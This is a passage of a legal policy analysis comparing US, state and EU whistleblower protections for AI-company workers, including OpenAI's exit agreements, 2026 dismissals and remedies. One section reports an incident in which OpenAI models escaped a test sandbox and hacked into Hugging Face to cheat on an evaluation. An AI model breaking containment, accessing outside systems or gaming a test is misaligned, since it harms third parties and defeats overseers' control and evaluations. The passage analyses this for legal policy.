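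By mid-October, the Senate had not passed the amendment. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists it as number 6115, one of more than 200 that senators submitted to the defense bill that day, and notes that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means that it is on file and senators can call it up later. The full House had passed its version of the defense bill by mid-October, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The amendment could still get into the final law through a Senate vote or through negotiations between the two chambers.

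Workers in New York and Illinois depend mostly on general whistleblower laws rather than the states' frontier AI laws. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects reports of illegality or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it covers former employees and many contractors. Illinois, which Sayidali and colleagues leave out, appears to offer much the same protection, because its amended Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of such dangers since January 2025.

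| Measure | Workers covered | Warnings covered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defense-bill amendment (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The same | Violations of federal law; dangers, by cross-reference |
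| SB 53, California | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53; dangers from a catastrophic risk |
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law |
| New York's and Illinois's general laws | Employees; in New York also former employees and many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers |

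### The Hugging Face incident under each test

The escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026 shows how much the choice of test matters. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that two models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI had found by the end of the month that the models had reached more outside organizations than it first reported.

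Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who correctly concludes, before the test, that the environment will not hold these particular models. The employee tells a manager, who goes ahead anyway. The employee then tells a federal agency, and OpenAI finds out and fires the employee.

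**Violation of law.** The employee would probably lose under this standard. Hacking into another company is a crime, but nobody had hacked anything when the employee gave the warning, and a developer whose model breaks out by accident has not obviously committed a crime. The employee's best argument would come from SB 53, which requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised stronger containment than the test had, the employee could report a violation, whether or not they worked on safety.

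The employee would have a good chance of showing a substantial and specific danger. The warning is specific because it concerns particular models, a particular test and an identifiable weakness. Whether the danger is substantial is more open to dispute, but a model that can break into other companies' systems without anyone directing it is plausibly a danger to public safety or national security. Whether the models actually escaped would not matter, provided the employee reasonably believed the danger existed.

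Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes AI agents getting into parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems before the incident. A warning from an employee who knew about something like that could hardly be called speculation.

The federal bill's wording about a failure to respond could still cause difficulty. In this version of the story, the manager ignored the warning, which is clearly a failure to respond. If the manager had added a safeguard and then gone ahead, OpenAI could argue that it had responded appropriately. The employee would then need a reasonable belief that the extra safeguard was inadequate.

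The federal bill's definition of a security vulnerability does not fit this case well, since no person was acquiring OpenAI's models. The employee might argue that a thief could exploit the same weaknesses that let a model get out. This would be plausible if the models could reach credentials for internal systems, but much less so if the only flaw was in an isolated test machine.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits this kind of event almost exactly, because it covers both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The difficulty is that the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. The statute covers foreseeable risk rather than actual harm, so the employee could argue that a model able to break into one company could as easily have broken into a hospital or an electricity network. But the employee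 would need reasonable cause to believe this about a single cybersecurity test before it had gone wrong. They would also have to be a covered employee, as someone on the evaluation team probably would be. A contractor who had set up the same environment would not be covered.

So the same warning from the same employee could be protected under the federal bill but not under SB 53's danger test. New York and Illinois might already protect employees better than California does, if their courts regard a cyberattack as a danger to public safety.

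### Broad or narrow wording

Broad wording can invite complaints that have little to do with AI. The federal bill's definition of AI includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and its definition of an employer covers most of the economy. Read literally, the bill might even treat unpaid overtime at a firm whose staff use a chatbot as a violation of federal law "committed during" the use of AI. A court might well reject that reading, but many workers could still file retaliation complaints based on it, and the Labor Department, which would receive them first, would have to sort through them. The Great American AI Act draft avoids this problem by requiring that the violation be related to AI.

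Vagueness could also make frontier developers harder to manage. Safety researchers are paid to find and argue about dangers, and their colleagues often disagree in good faith about whether a risk is acceptable. If any memo about a risk might be a protected disclosure, a researcher later dismissed for poor work could claim that the memo was the real reason. The company could still win by proving otherwise, but it would have to go through the dispute, and some managers might respond by keeping worried people out of important discussions.

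I would give these costs less weight than they might first appear to deserve, were it not for the number of employers involved. 

Protecting workers from retaliation does not require anyone to investigate their warnings, so an agency that receives a weak report has to do little more than read it. The danger test is also familiar, since courts have applied it to federal employees for decades and New York applies it to private employers in every industry.

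There is little evidence specific to AI so far. Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized figures on the warnings received from covered employees. Because SB 53 covers so few people, a large number of warnings would support the fear that broader protections would bring in too many to handle. A small number would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that there was little to report, that few employees qualified, or that those who did were afraid to come forward.

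Narrow wording leads people to keep quiet about serious risks that are legal. Workers have to decide whether to speak while the facts are still uncertain, and few engineers can estimate whether an accident would do $1 billion in damage or $200 million. Cautious people will assume that they are not protected. A high threshold also excludes reports of near misses, which are some of the most useful. The Hugging Face incident did limited damage, but it showed that models could get out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. It would have been better to learn this from an employee's warning.

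The risk of too many reports comes mostly from covering every employer and every use of AI, while the risk that workers will stay silent comes from the test for which dangers count. A drafter worried about too many reports could keep the federal bill's danger test but apply it only to companies that develop advanced models and the contractors and evaluators who work for them. This seems better than raising the amount of harm a worker must foresee. The narrower coverage would leave out the nurse with the faulty diagnostic system, though, and might leave out smaller developers. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

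Luskin also suggests protecting workers who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. Luskin's example is the rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni model in 2024, which employees described to the press. Workers could apply this standard more easily than one based on danger, because they would only need to compare what the company wrote with what it did. But a company could reduce its exposure by writing vaguer or fewer rules. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework on listed subjects and follow it, although they still choose how demanding to make it. A federal law that adopted Luskin's idea would need a similar requirement, because otherwise the companies with the weakest safety rules would face the least risk of being reported by their employees.

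## Deciding whom a worker may tell, and what a confidentiality agreement can forbid

A worker with a well-founded warning can lose all legal protection by giving it to the wrong person. Whistleblower statutes list the recipients they cover, and an American employer can usually fire someone who tells anyone else. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and SB 53 both cover reports to supervisors and to government, and neither mentions journalists or private evaluators. Employees who have signed a confidentiality agreement must also work out whether a report would breach it.

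### Supervisors and colleagues

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects workers who report to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate or act on the problem. California's general whistleblower statute, set out in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), also covers reports to supervisors and to colleagues with authority to investigate or correct a violation. It applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, as it is for safety researchers.

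SB 53 is slightly narrower. Under the text FindLaw reproduces, an employee may report a catastrophic risk to someone with authority over them, or to "another covered employee" who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A company lawyer who has no responsibility for safety incidents might not fit either category.

The case for protecting internal reports is that a manager can fix a problem or delay a release the same day, and no secrets leave the company. But a statute has to cover internal reports clearly. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation rule did not protect a man who had complained only inside his company, because the Act defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

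Supervisors are a poor choice to receive a report when they made the decision that worries the worker. They also know who complained. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the objections and accused the executive of sex discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies.

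Neither the federal bill nor California law requires workers to report internally first. Companies might prefer such a rule because it would let them correct mistakes and misunderstandings before a regulator heard of them. But it would also give a dishonest manager time to identify the worker and tamper with the evidence, and would delay action in an emergency.

### An anonymous channel inside the company

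SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal channel. It works as follows:

1. A covered employee discloses information anonymously, believing in good faith that it indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53.
2. The company updates the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.
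4. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

The third step is probably the most valuable, because it makes warnings harder for middle managers to suppress. But it is slow, so a company could release a model before its directors heard of an objection to it.

The anonymity is also weak. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not expressly bar companies from trying to identify the sender, and that few people may be able to use the process. If only four people saw a test result, a report about it is hardly anonymous. The law requires a "reasonable" process but does not specify who should run it, so a company could assign it to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

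The good-faith standard for using the channel can also expose workers to retaliation, because legal protection still requires reasonable cause. As LawAI notes, someone who met only the good-faith standard could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. Protecting every good-faith report made through the channel would solve this with few drawbacks.

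The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not require companies to set up a reporting channel. It would protect an anonymous report that reached the right person, but a worker at a company without a channel would have to find a way to send the report.

### Regulators

The federal bill protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, or any regulatory or law enforcement agency. It also covers workers who start, assist or testify in an investigation. SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of catastrophic risk to California's attorney general or a "federal authority", a term the law does not define.

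The case for protecting reports to government is strong because an agency can demand documents and compare the worker's account with the company's, and officials have a legal duty to protect confidential business information. But finding the right agency is difficult.

If a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects an employee who warns the attorney general but not one who warns the state's Office of Emergency Services. An employee might reasonably choose the wrong office, because SB 53 has developers send their own reports of critical safety incidents to Emergency Services. An employee who reports a violation of law is protected at either office, because the general statute covers reports to any government agency.

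The federal bill has a similar problem with CAISI, which probably has more relevant expertise than any other civilian agency but does not regulate anybody. A developer could therefore argue that CAISI is neither a "regulatory official" nor a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". SB 53's vaguer phrase, "federal authority", fits CAISI better. Congress could remove the doubt by naming CAISI or by protecting reports to any federal agency.

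A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI argues that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The statute that created the attorney general's whistleblower hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, so LawAI somewhat overstates its criticism that reports to the state lack confidentiality requirements. An employee would still want to know whether their identity stays confidential after that review.

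### Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports to any member or committee of Congress. LawAI doubts that SB 53's "federal authority" includes members of Congress. California's general statute covers information given to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing. That should include a congressional committee investigating an AI company, but it is less clear that the statute covers a letter to a single senator.

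Congress is a useful place to report concerns because no agency is clearly responsible for frontier AI. Committees can issue subpoenas and hold hearings, and legislators who learn of a danger that is legal can change the law. The main argument against letting workers go to Congress is that secrets could get out. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, so a company could do little about a member who read its trade secrets aloud at a hearing. Most members' offices are also poorly equipped to judge a technical claim or to store sensitive details about a model. A worker therefore has reason to approach a committee's investigators first, but these risks hardly justify letting a company fire someone for writing to their representative.

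### Outside evaluators

None of these measures names private evaluators as recipients, although an evaluator may be the outsider best able to understand a technical warning. If an employee knows that the company gave evaluators an unrepresentative version of a model, telling them could prevent a false conclusion and would be quicker and more useful than explaining the matter to a prosecutor.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside AI safety organizations. There are good reasons for this view. A private group has no public duties, it may work with the company's competitors, and its security may be poor. If the law protected disclosures to any group concerned with AI safety, employees could choose their own recipients and companies would lose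 control of valuable secrets.

These objections are much weaker for an evaluator that the developer chose or that the law requires it to accept. The developer or the government has already vetted that evaluator and can bind it to secrecy in an access agreement. A statute could protect what employees tell the evaluator about the matter under examination, without protecting disclosures to every nonprofit interested in AI.

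### The press

Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 expressly protects disclosures to journalists. LawAI notes that this is true even if the danger is imminent. Federal labor law can protect employees who speak to reporters together about their working conditions, but a model's risk to the public is not obviously a working condition.

Congress has given government workers broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally protects their disclosures to anyone, including journalists, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits its release. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights.

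The strongest argument against protecting disclosures to the press is that they can't be taken back. A mistaken story can seriously harm a company, and an accurate one might tell attackers about a weakness before anyone has fixed it. But publicity sometimes works when other approaches have failed. OpenAI changed its exit agreements in 2024 after reporters obtained them, without a regulator forcing it to.

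### The European channels

The European Union protects public disclosures under certain conditions. Its Whistleblower Directive, Directive 2019/1937, required member states to have national rules in force by December 17, 2021, with two more years allowed for internal channels at companies with 50 to 249 workers. The procedure is as follows:

1. A company with at least 50 workers provides an internal channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential, and acknowledges a report within seven days.
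2. An impartial person or department follows up and gives feedback within three months of the acknowledgment.
3. The worker can also go to a public authority, either afterwards or straight away. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
4. The worker can go public if the authority did not take appropriate action in time. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority would probably not deal with the problem or that reporting to it would risk retaliation.

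The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, accepts them through an online tool it opened on November 24, 2025. Someone with a professional connection to a model's developer can report in any official EU language, then use a secure inbox to read updates and answer the Office's questions.

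Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of violations of the Act, but only from August 2, 2026, eight months after the tool became available. Until then, a worker who used the tool had the Directive's protection only if the report also concerned another subject the Directive covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive covers only breaches of EU law, not dangers as such, although the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks means many dangers could also be breaches. It also works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool but would probably have to rely on American law if the company found out and fired them. California's general statute would not help much, because it covers violations of state, federal and local rules but not European ones.

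| Recipient | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53, for warnings of catastrophic risk | California's general law, for violations | EU Directive, for breaches of EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required of large developers | Not required | Internal channel required; anonymity depends on the country |
| Regulator | Yes | State attorney general or a "federal authority" | Any government agency | Yes |
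| Congress | Yes | Unclear | Investigating committees, probably | Not applicable |
| Outside evaluator | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Press | Not named | Not named | Not named | Under conditions |

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

A contract can silence a worker in several ways. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's private information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even if the criticism is based on public facts. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private hearing, out of public view. The company may never have to enforce these terms, because a worker who is unsure what they allow and cannot afford a lawsuit will often say nothing.

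Departing OpenAI employees also risked losing a great deal of money. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked them to sign an exit agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. According to the passage Willison quotes, it barred them from criticizing OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares or similar interests they had already earned.

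Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, refused to sign the agreement. He had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity terms, with the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures do not prove that Altman noticed the terms, but they make his claim that he did not know harder to accept.

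Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to former employees on May 23 that it had not canceled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reported that the company also told CNBC it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones. It made an exception for mutual clauses, under which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

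These changes removed the worst of the threat, but employees still had confidentiality obligations, which the "Right to Warn" letter criticized less than two weeks later. The changes were also voluntary and applied only to OpenAI.

No one knows how many warnings such contracts have suppressed, and it is hard to find out. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says that AI companies' "alleged" use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages reports to the federal government, including Congress, and 22 advocacy groups have written in support of his bill. But the terms of the OpenAI agreement required employees to stay silent to keep money they had already earned, and this very likely had some effect.

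### Legal tools against silencing contracts

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving or altering the rights it creates, including any agreement that requires a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief under the bill. So a company could not use an exit agreement to get around the ban on retaliation. Canceling a former employee's equity because they wrote to a senator would very likely be retaliation, since the bill covers former workers and forbids discrimination "in any other manner".

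But the bill bans waivers only of the rights it grants. Because it does not protect disclosures to the press, a lifelong promise not to criticize the company to journalists could remain enforceable. The bill also does not forbid companies to write misleading terms. An employee whose agreement bars them from speaking to "any third party" may not know that a statute still allows them to speak to regulators.

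SB 53 deals with this problem more directly by forbidding a frontier developer even to make a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Developers must also tell these employees about their rights, for example through a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written notice that the employees acknowledge. Congress could easily add both rules to the federal bill.

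SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, expressly including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over terms in its separation agreements. The rule therefore applies to AI developers whether or not they are publicly traded, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under it.

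The SEC's rule is useful when a developer has lied to investors about safety, but it does not help a worker whose warning has nothing to do with securities law.

The third tool is an immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company that leaves notice of the immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees from an employee who did not receive notice.

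Like older whistleblower laws, this immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. Suppose an engineer gives a federal agency confidential test results showing a serious danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation only if giving the agency those results was a "lawful act". The company could argue that it was unlawful because it revealed trade secrets and the immunity did not apply. Courts might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but extending the immunity to every disclosure to government that the bill protects would be safer.

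California's general statute has a related weakness. According to Justia's text, it does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Developers treat much of what they know about their models as secret, so this exception could leave some of the most informative reports unprotected. SB 53's protections contain no such exception, so the employees they cover are better protected in this respect than their colleagues.

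### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, tests what the law does for employees who talk to outside evaluators. News of the dismissals broke on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

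OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not disclosed the specific violations, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

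The researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
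- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

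All three also deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press. Their account and the company's are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job when he spoke to METR and still have told it something OpenAI's policies did not allow, especially if those policies were changing.

Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". It is doubtful that conversations with evaluators count as whistleblowing under the statutes. Bullock said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private third parties such as safety organizations. METR is not a government body, and its staff are not OpenAI employees, so they are not among the recipients listed in California's general statute or SB 53. A report can be protected even if making it is part of the employee's job, but that rule does not help Korbak here because the report must still go to a listed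 recipient.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it were law, would give Korbak a better argument. It covers reports to an "individual working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, and does not expressly require that person to be an employee. METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI could reply that an independent evaluator, by definition, does not work for the company. That reply would probably be stronger the more independent the evaluator was, an awkward result for a law meant to encourage scrutiny. Korbak would also have to show that what he told METR concerned a violation, a security lapse or a failure to respond to a danger, not just technical background. The argument would be little help in defending Balesni's contacts with people at other companies.

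According to the letter, Balesni discussed his monitoring work internally, with directors and senior executives. SB 53 might apply if OpenAI dismissed him for warning them of a danger, because the catastrophic risks it covers include a model evading its developer's control. He would need to have been a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the danger was that serious. By Wang's account, the reason OpenAI gave her did not involve a disclosure to anybody. She would have a whistleblower claim only if the email was a pretext and the real reason was a protected report.

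Reports to government would also have been safer. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI the same week the dismissals became public. The state's general statute protects employees who give information about a suspected violation to a public body that is investigating, and it applies even if the employer just believes that an employee has made or may make such a disclosure. Neither side has said that this played any part in the dismissals.

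The researchers could also try the public-policy exception to employment at will. But California courts look for the policy in a statute or constitutional provision, and they might hesitate to find one that protects talking to evaluators when the legislature left evaluators off its list.

Whatever the facts turn out to be, employees who work with evaluators currently depend on the company's own rules for protection. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI has said it agrees with their recommendations. A statute could require any developer that gives an evaluator access to put such rules in writing, and could protect employees who follow them when answering the evaluator's questions. The developer could still dismiss an employee who sent out model weights or unrelated secrets, but it would have to cite a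 rule that the employee could have read beforehand.

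## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy

A worker who is fired after giving a protected warning to the right person has to show that the warning was part of the reason. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to a federal jury if the department is slow. The Act's standard of proof favors workers, but its remedy is less certain because it would double lost pay without specifying whether pay includes equity, which can be half of what an engineer at an AI company earns.

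### The complaint to the Labor Department

Suppose that the bill is law, and that an engineer writes to the Attorney General about a developer's failure to fix a dangerous model. The developer finds out and dismisses the engineer on March 1. The bill borrows its procedure from a statute that protects airline workers, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), whose text appears in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. The case would go as follows:

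1. The engineer files a complaint with the Labor Department within 90 days, by May 30. The department notifies the company.
2. The engineer makes an initial showing that the letter contributed to the dismissal. Without one, the department must dismiss the complaint and may not investigate.
3. OSHA, the department's safety agency, has 60 days from receiving the complaint to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe it. If there is, OSHA issues a preliminary order, which can put the engineer back in the job.
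4. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. If neither does, the preliminary order becomes final and no court can review it.
5. After a hearing, the department has 120 days to issue a final order. The loser can take that order to a federal court of appeals within 60 days.

An administrative law judge holds the hearing, and the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board decides appeals. OSHA (2015) explains these steps in its rules for rail and transit workers, who use much the same procedure. The complaint and an interview can be enough for the initial showing, particularly if the worker was dismissed soon after the report.

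The filing deadline is a bigger obstacle. The bill doesn't set one, so the aviation statute's 90 days would apply. In that time, a dismissed engineer has to find a lawyer and may also be negotiating severance with the company they would be accusing. Rail workers get 180 days, according to the Labor Department's rules, so Congress could lengthen the period without changing the rest of the procedure.

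### Going to federal court

The engineer can sue in a federal district court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, unless the engineer caused the delay in bad faith. The department will probably often take longer than that, because the time allowed for the investigation, the objections and the final order comes to 210 days, not counting the hearing.

Either side can demand a jury. An article in the National Law Review lists the right to sue in federal court and the right to a jury trial among the procedures that any AI whistleblower law needs. A lawsuit also lets the engineer demand the company's emails and personnel records, though it costs far more than a complaint to the department.

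The time limits for suing look generous. The bill bars a suit filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the important facts, and in any case after ten years. It does not specify which of the first two limits governs when they differ. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of amendments proposed by two groups that want stronger protection, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) assume that the later one does. They are probably right, since the ten-year limit would otherwise have no effect.

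But only someone who has first complained to the department can sue. An engineer who waits four months to complain will miss the 90-day deadline and usually lose both routes, even though the limit for lawsuits is six years. Gitau and colleagues describe the six-year limit in their comparison of the bill with best practice, but they do not propose extending the 90-day deadline.

### What each side must prove

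The engineer must show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the letter was a contributing factor in the dismissal. This means showing that the letter more likely than not played some part in the decision, even if it wasn't the main reason. If the manager dismissed the engineer partly for missing several deadlines and partly out of annoyance about the letter, the annoyance would be enough.

The company can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. The company might show that it had dismissed other engineers with similar records, or that the manager had asked for the dismissal before anyone knew about the letter. A manager's testimony that the deadlines were the real reason would probably not be enough on its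 own.

Most employment cases are harder for workers. Under the usual test, from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the worker must then prove that the reason is a pretext. A worker with a mediocre record may find that almost impossible, because the company can point to real problems with their performance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses the aviation statute's burdens of proof instead, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under the Act does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

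In *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway*, the DOL Administrative Review Board allowed judges to consider the employer's reasons at the first stage, when deciding whether the report contributed at all to the employer's action. A strong enough explanation can therefore defeat the worker's claim before the second stage, where the higher standard applies.

The bill applies the aviation statute's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department, but its clause on lawsuits does not mention them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly applies them to both. A company sued under the AI bill could argue that the omission was deliberate, and that the words "because of" in the ban on retaliation require the engineer to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the letter. A court might well reject this argument, since it would leave workers worse off for using their right under the bill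 to sue. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that applies the same burdens to lawsuits.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court settled a similar dispute over the state's general whistleblower statute by choosing the contributing-factor test over *McDonnell Douglas*. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, a guide from the law firm Seyfarth, says the decision made claims under the statute harder for employers to defend.

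### The January 2026 dismissal

OpenAI's dismissal of the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove a motive even under a favorable test. Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy, had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Sam Altman announced in October 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety.

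Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired the executive after a leave of absence. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies.

That reason does not rule out retaliation. A colleague could have complained sincerely, and executives tired of her objections could have been readier to act on the complaint. If the federal bill had been law and she could prove that they were, her objections would count as a contributing factor. She would not have to prove the accusation false, although doing so would help her a great deal.

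OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired her anyway. Useful evidence would include the date of the colleague's complaint, notes from any investigation, and the treatment of other executives who had faced similar accusations. Nearly all of it would be in the company's files. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation. That fairly describes what outsiders know, but it is probably too pessimistic about a case in which she could obtain those files and OpenAI had the heavier burden of proof.

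She would first have to show that her objections were protected. A warning that the product would expose children to sexual material might well concern a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but an opinion that adult mode was a bad product would not.

If a company dismisses a worker soon after she raises concerns, the timing helps her prove retaliation. But timing is imperfect evidence, because a worker who expects to be dismissed can raise concerns first. A company with a genuine reason for the dismissal is best protected by records made before she raised them.

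### What a worker who wins receives

If the engineer wins, the bill requires the department or the court to order:

- reinstatement, with the seniority the engineer would have had
- twice the back pay owed, with interest
- compensatory damages, including litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorney's fees
- any other appropriate remedy

The company cannot use an arbitration clause to keep the engineer from seeking this relief. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls the relief a "fully make-whole remedy". The center concedes that the bill has no punitive damages but says that double back pay serves a similar purpose without the extremely heavy burden of proof required for punitive damages.

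However, the engineer gets nothing if the company proves that it would have dismissed them anyway. The aviation statute then forbids relief even if the report contributed to the dismissal, and California's general statute works the same way. Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* describes a case in which the employer proved this, the jury awarded no damages, and an appeals court refused to treat the worker as the winning party for attorney's fees. A lawyer considering such a case on contingency has to allow for that result.

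### A worked example with equity

Whether double back pay fully compensates the engineer depends largely on equity. In a hypothetical case, the engineer had a salary of $300,000 and $1.2 million in unvested shares that would have vested evenly over the next four years. The engineer is out of work for 18 months, then takes a job at the same salary but with no equity.

The engineer has lost $450,000 in salary and $1.2 million in shares, or $1.65 million altogether. Of the shares, $450,000 would have vested during the 18 months and $750,000 later. The award, before interest and legal costs, depends on how the court treats them:

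| Treatment of the unvested shares | Award | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| They do not count | $900,000 | 55% |
| Those due to vest in the 18 months count as back pay | $1.8 million | 109% |
| All count as ordinary damages, without doubling | $2.1 million | 127% |
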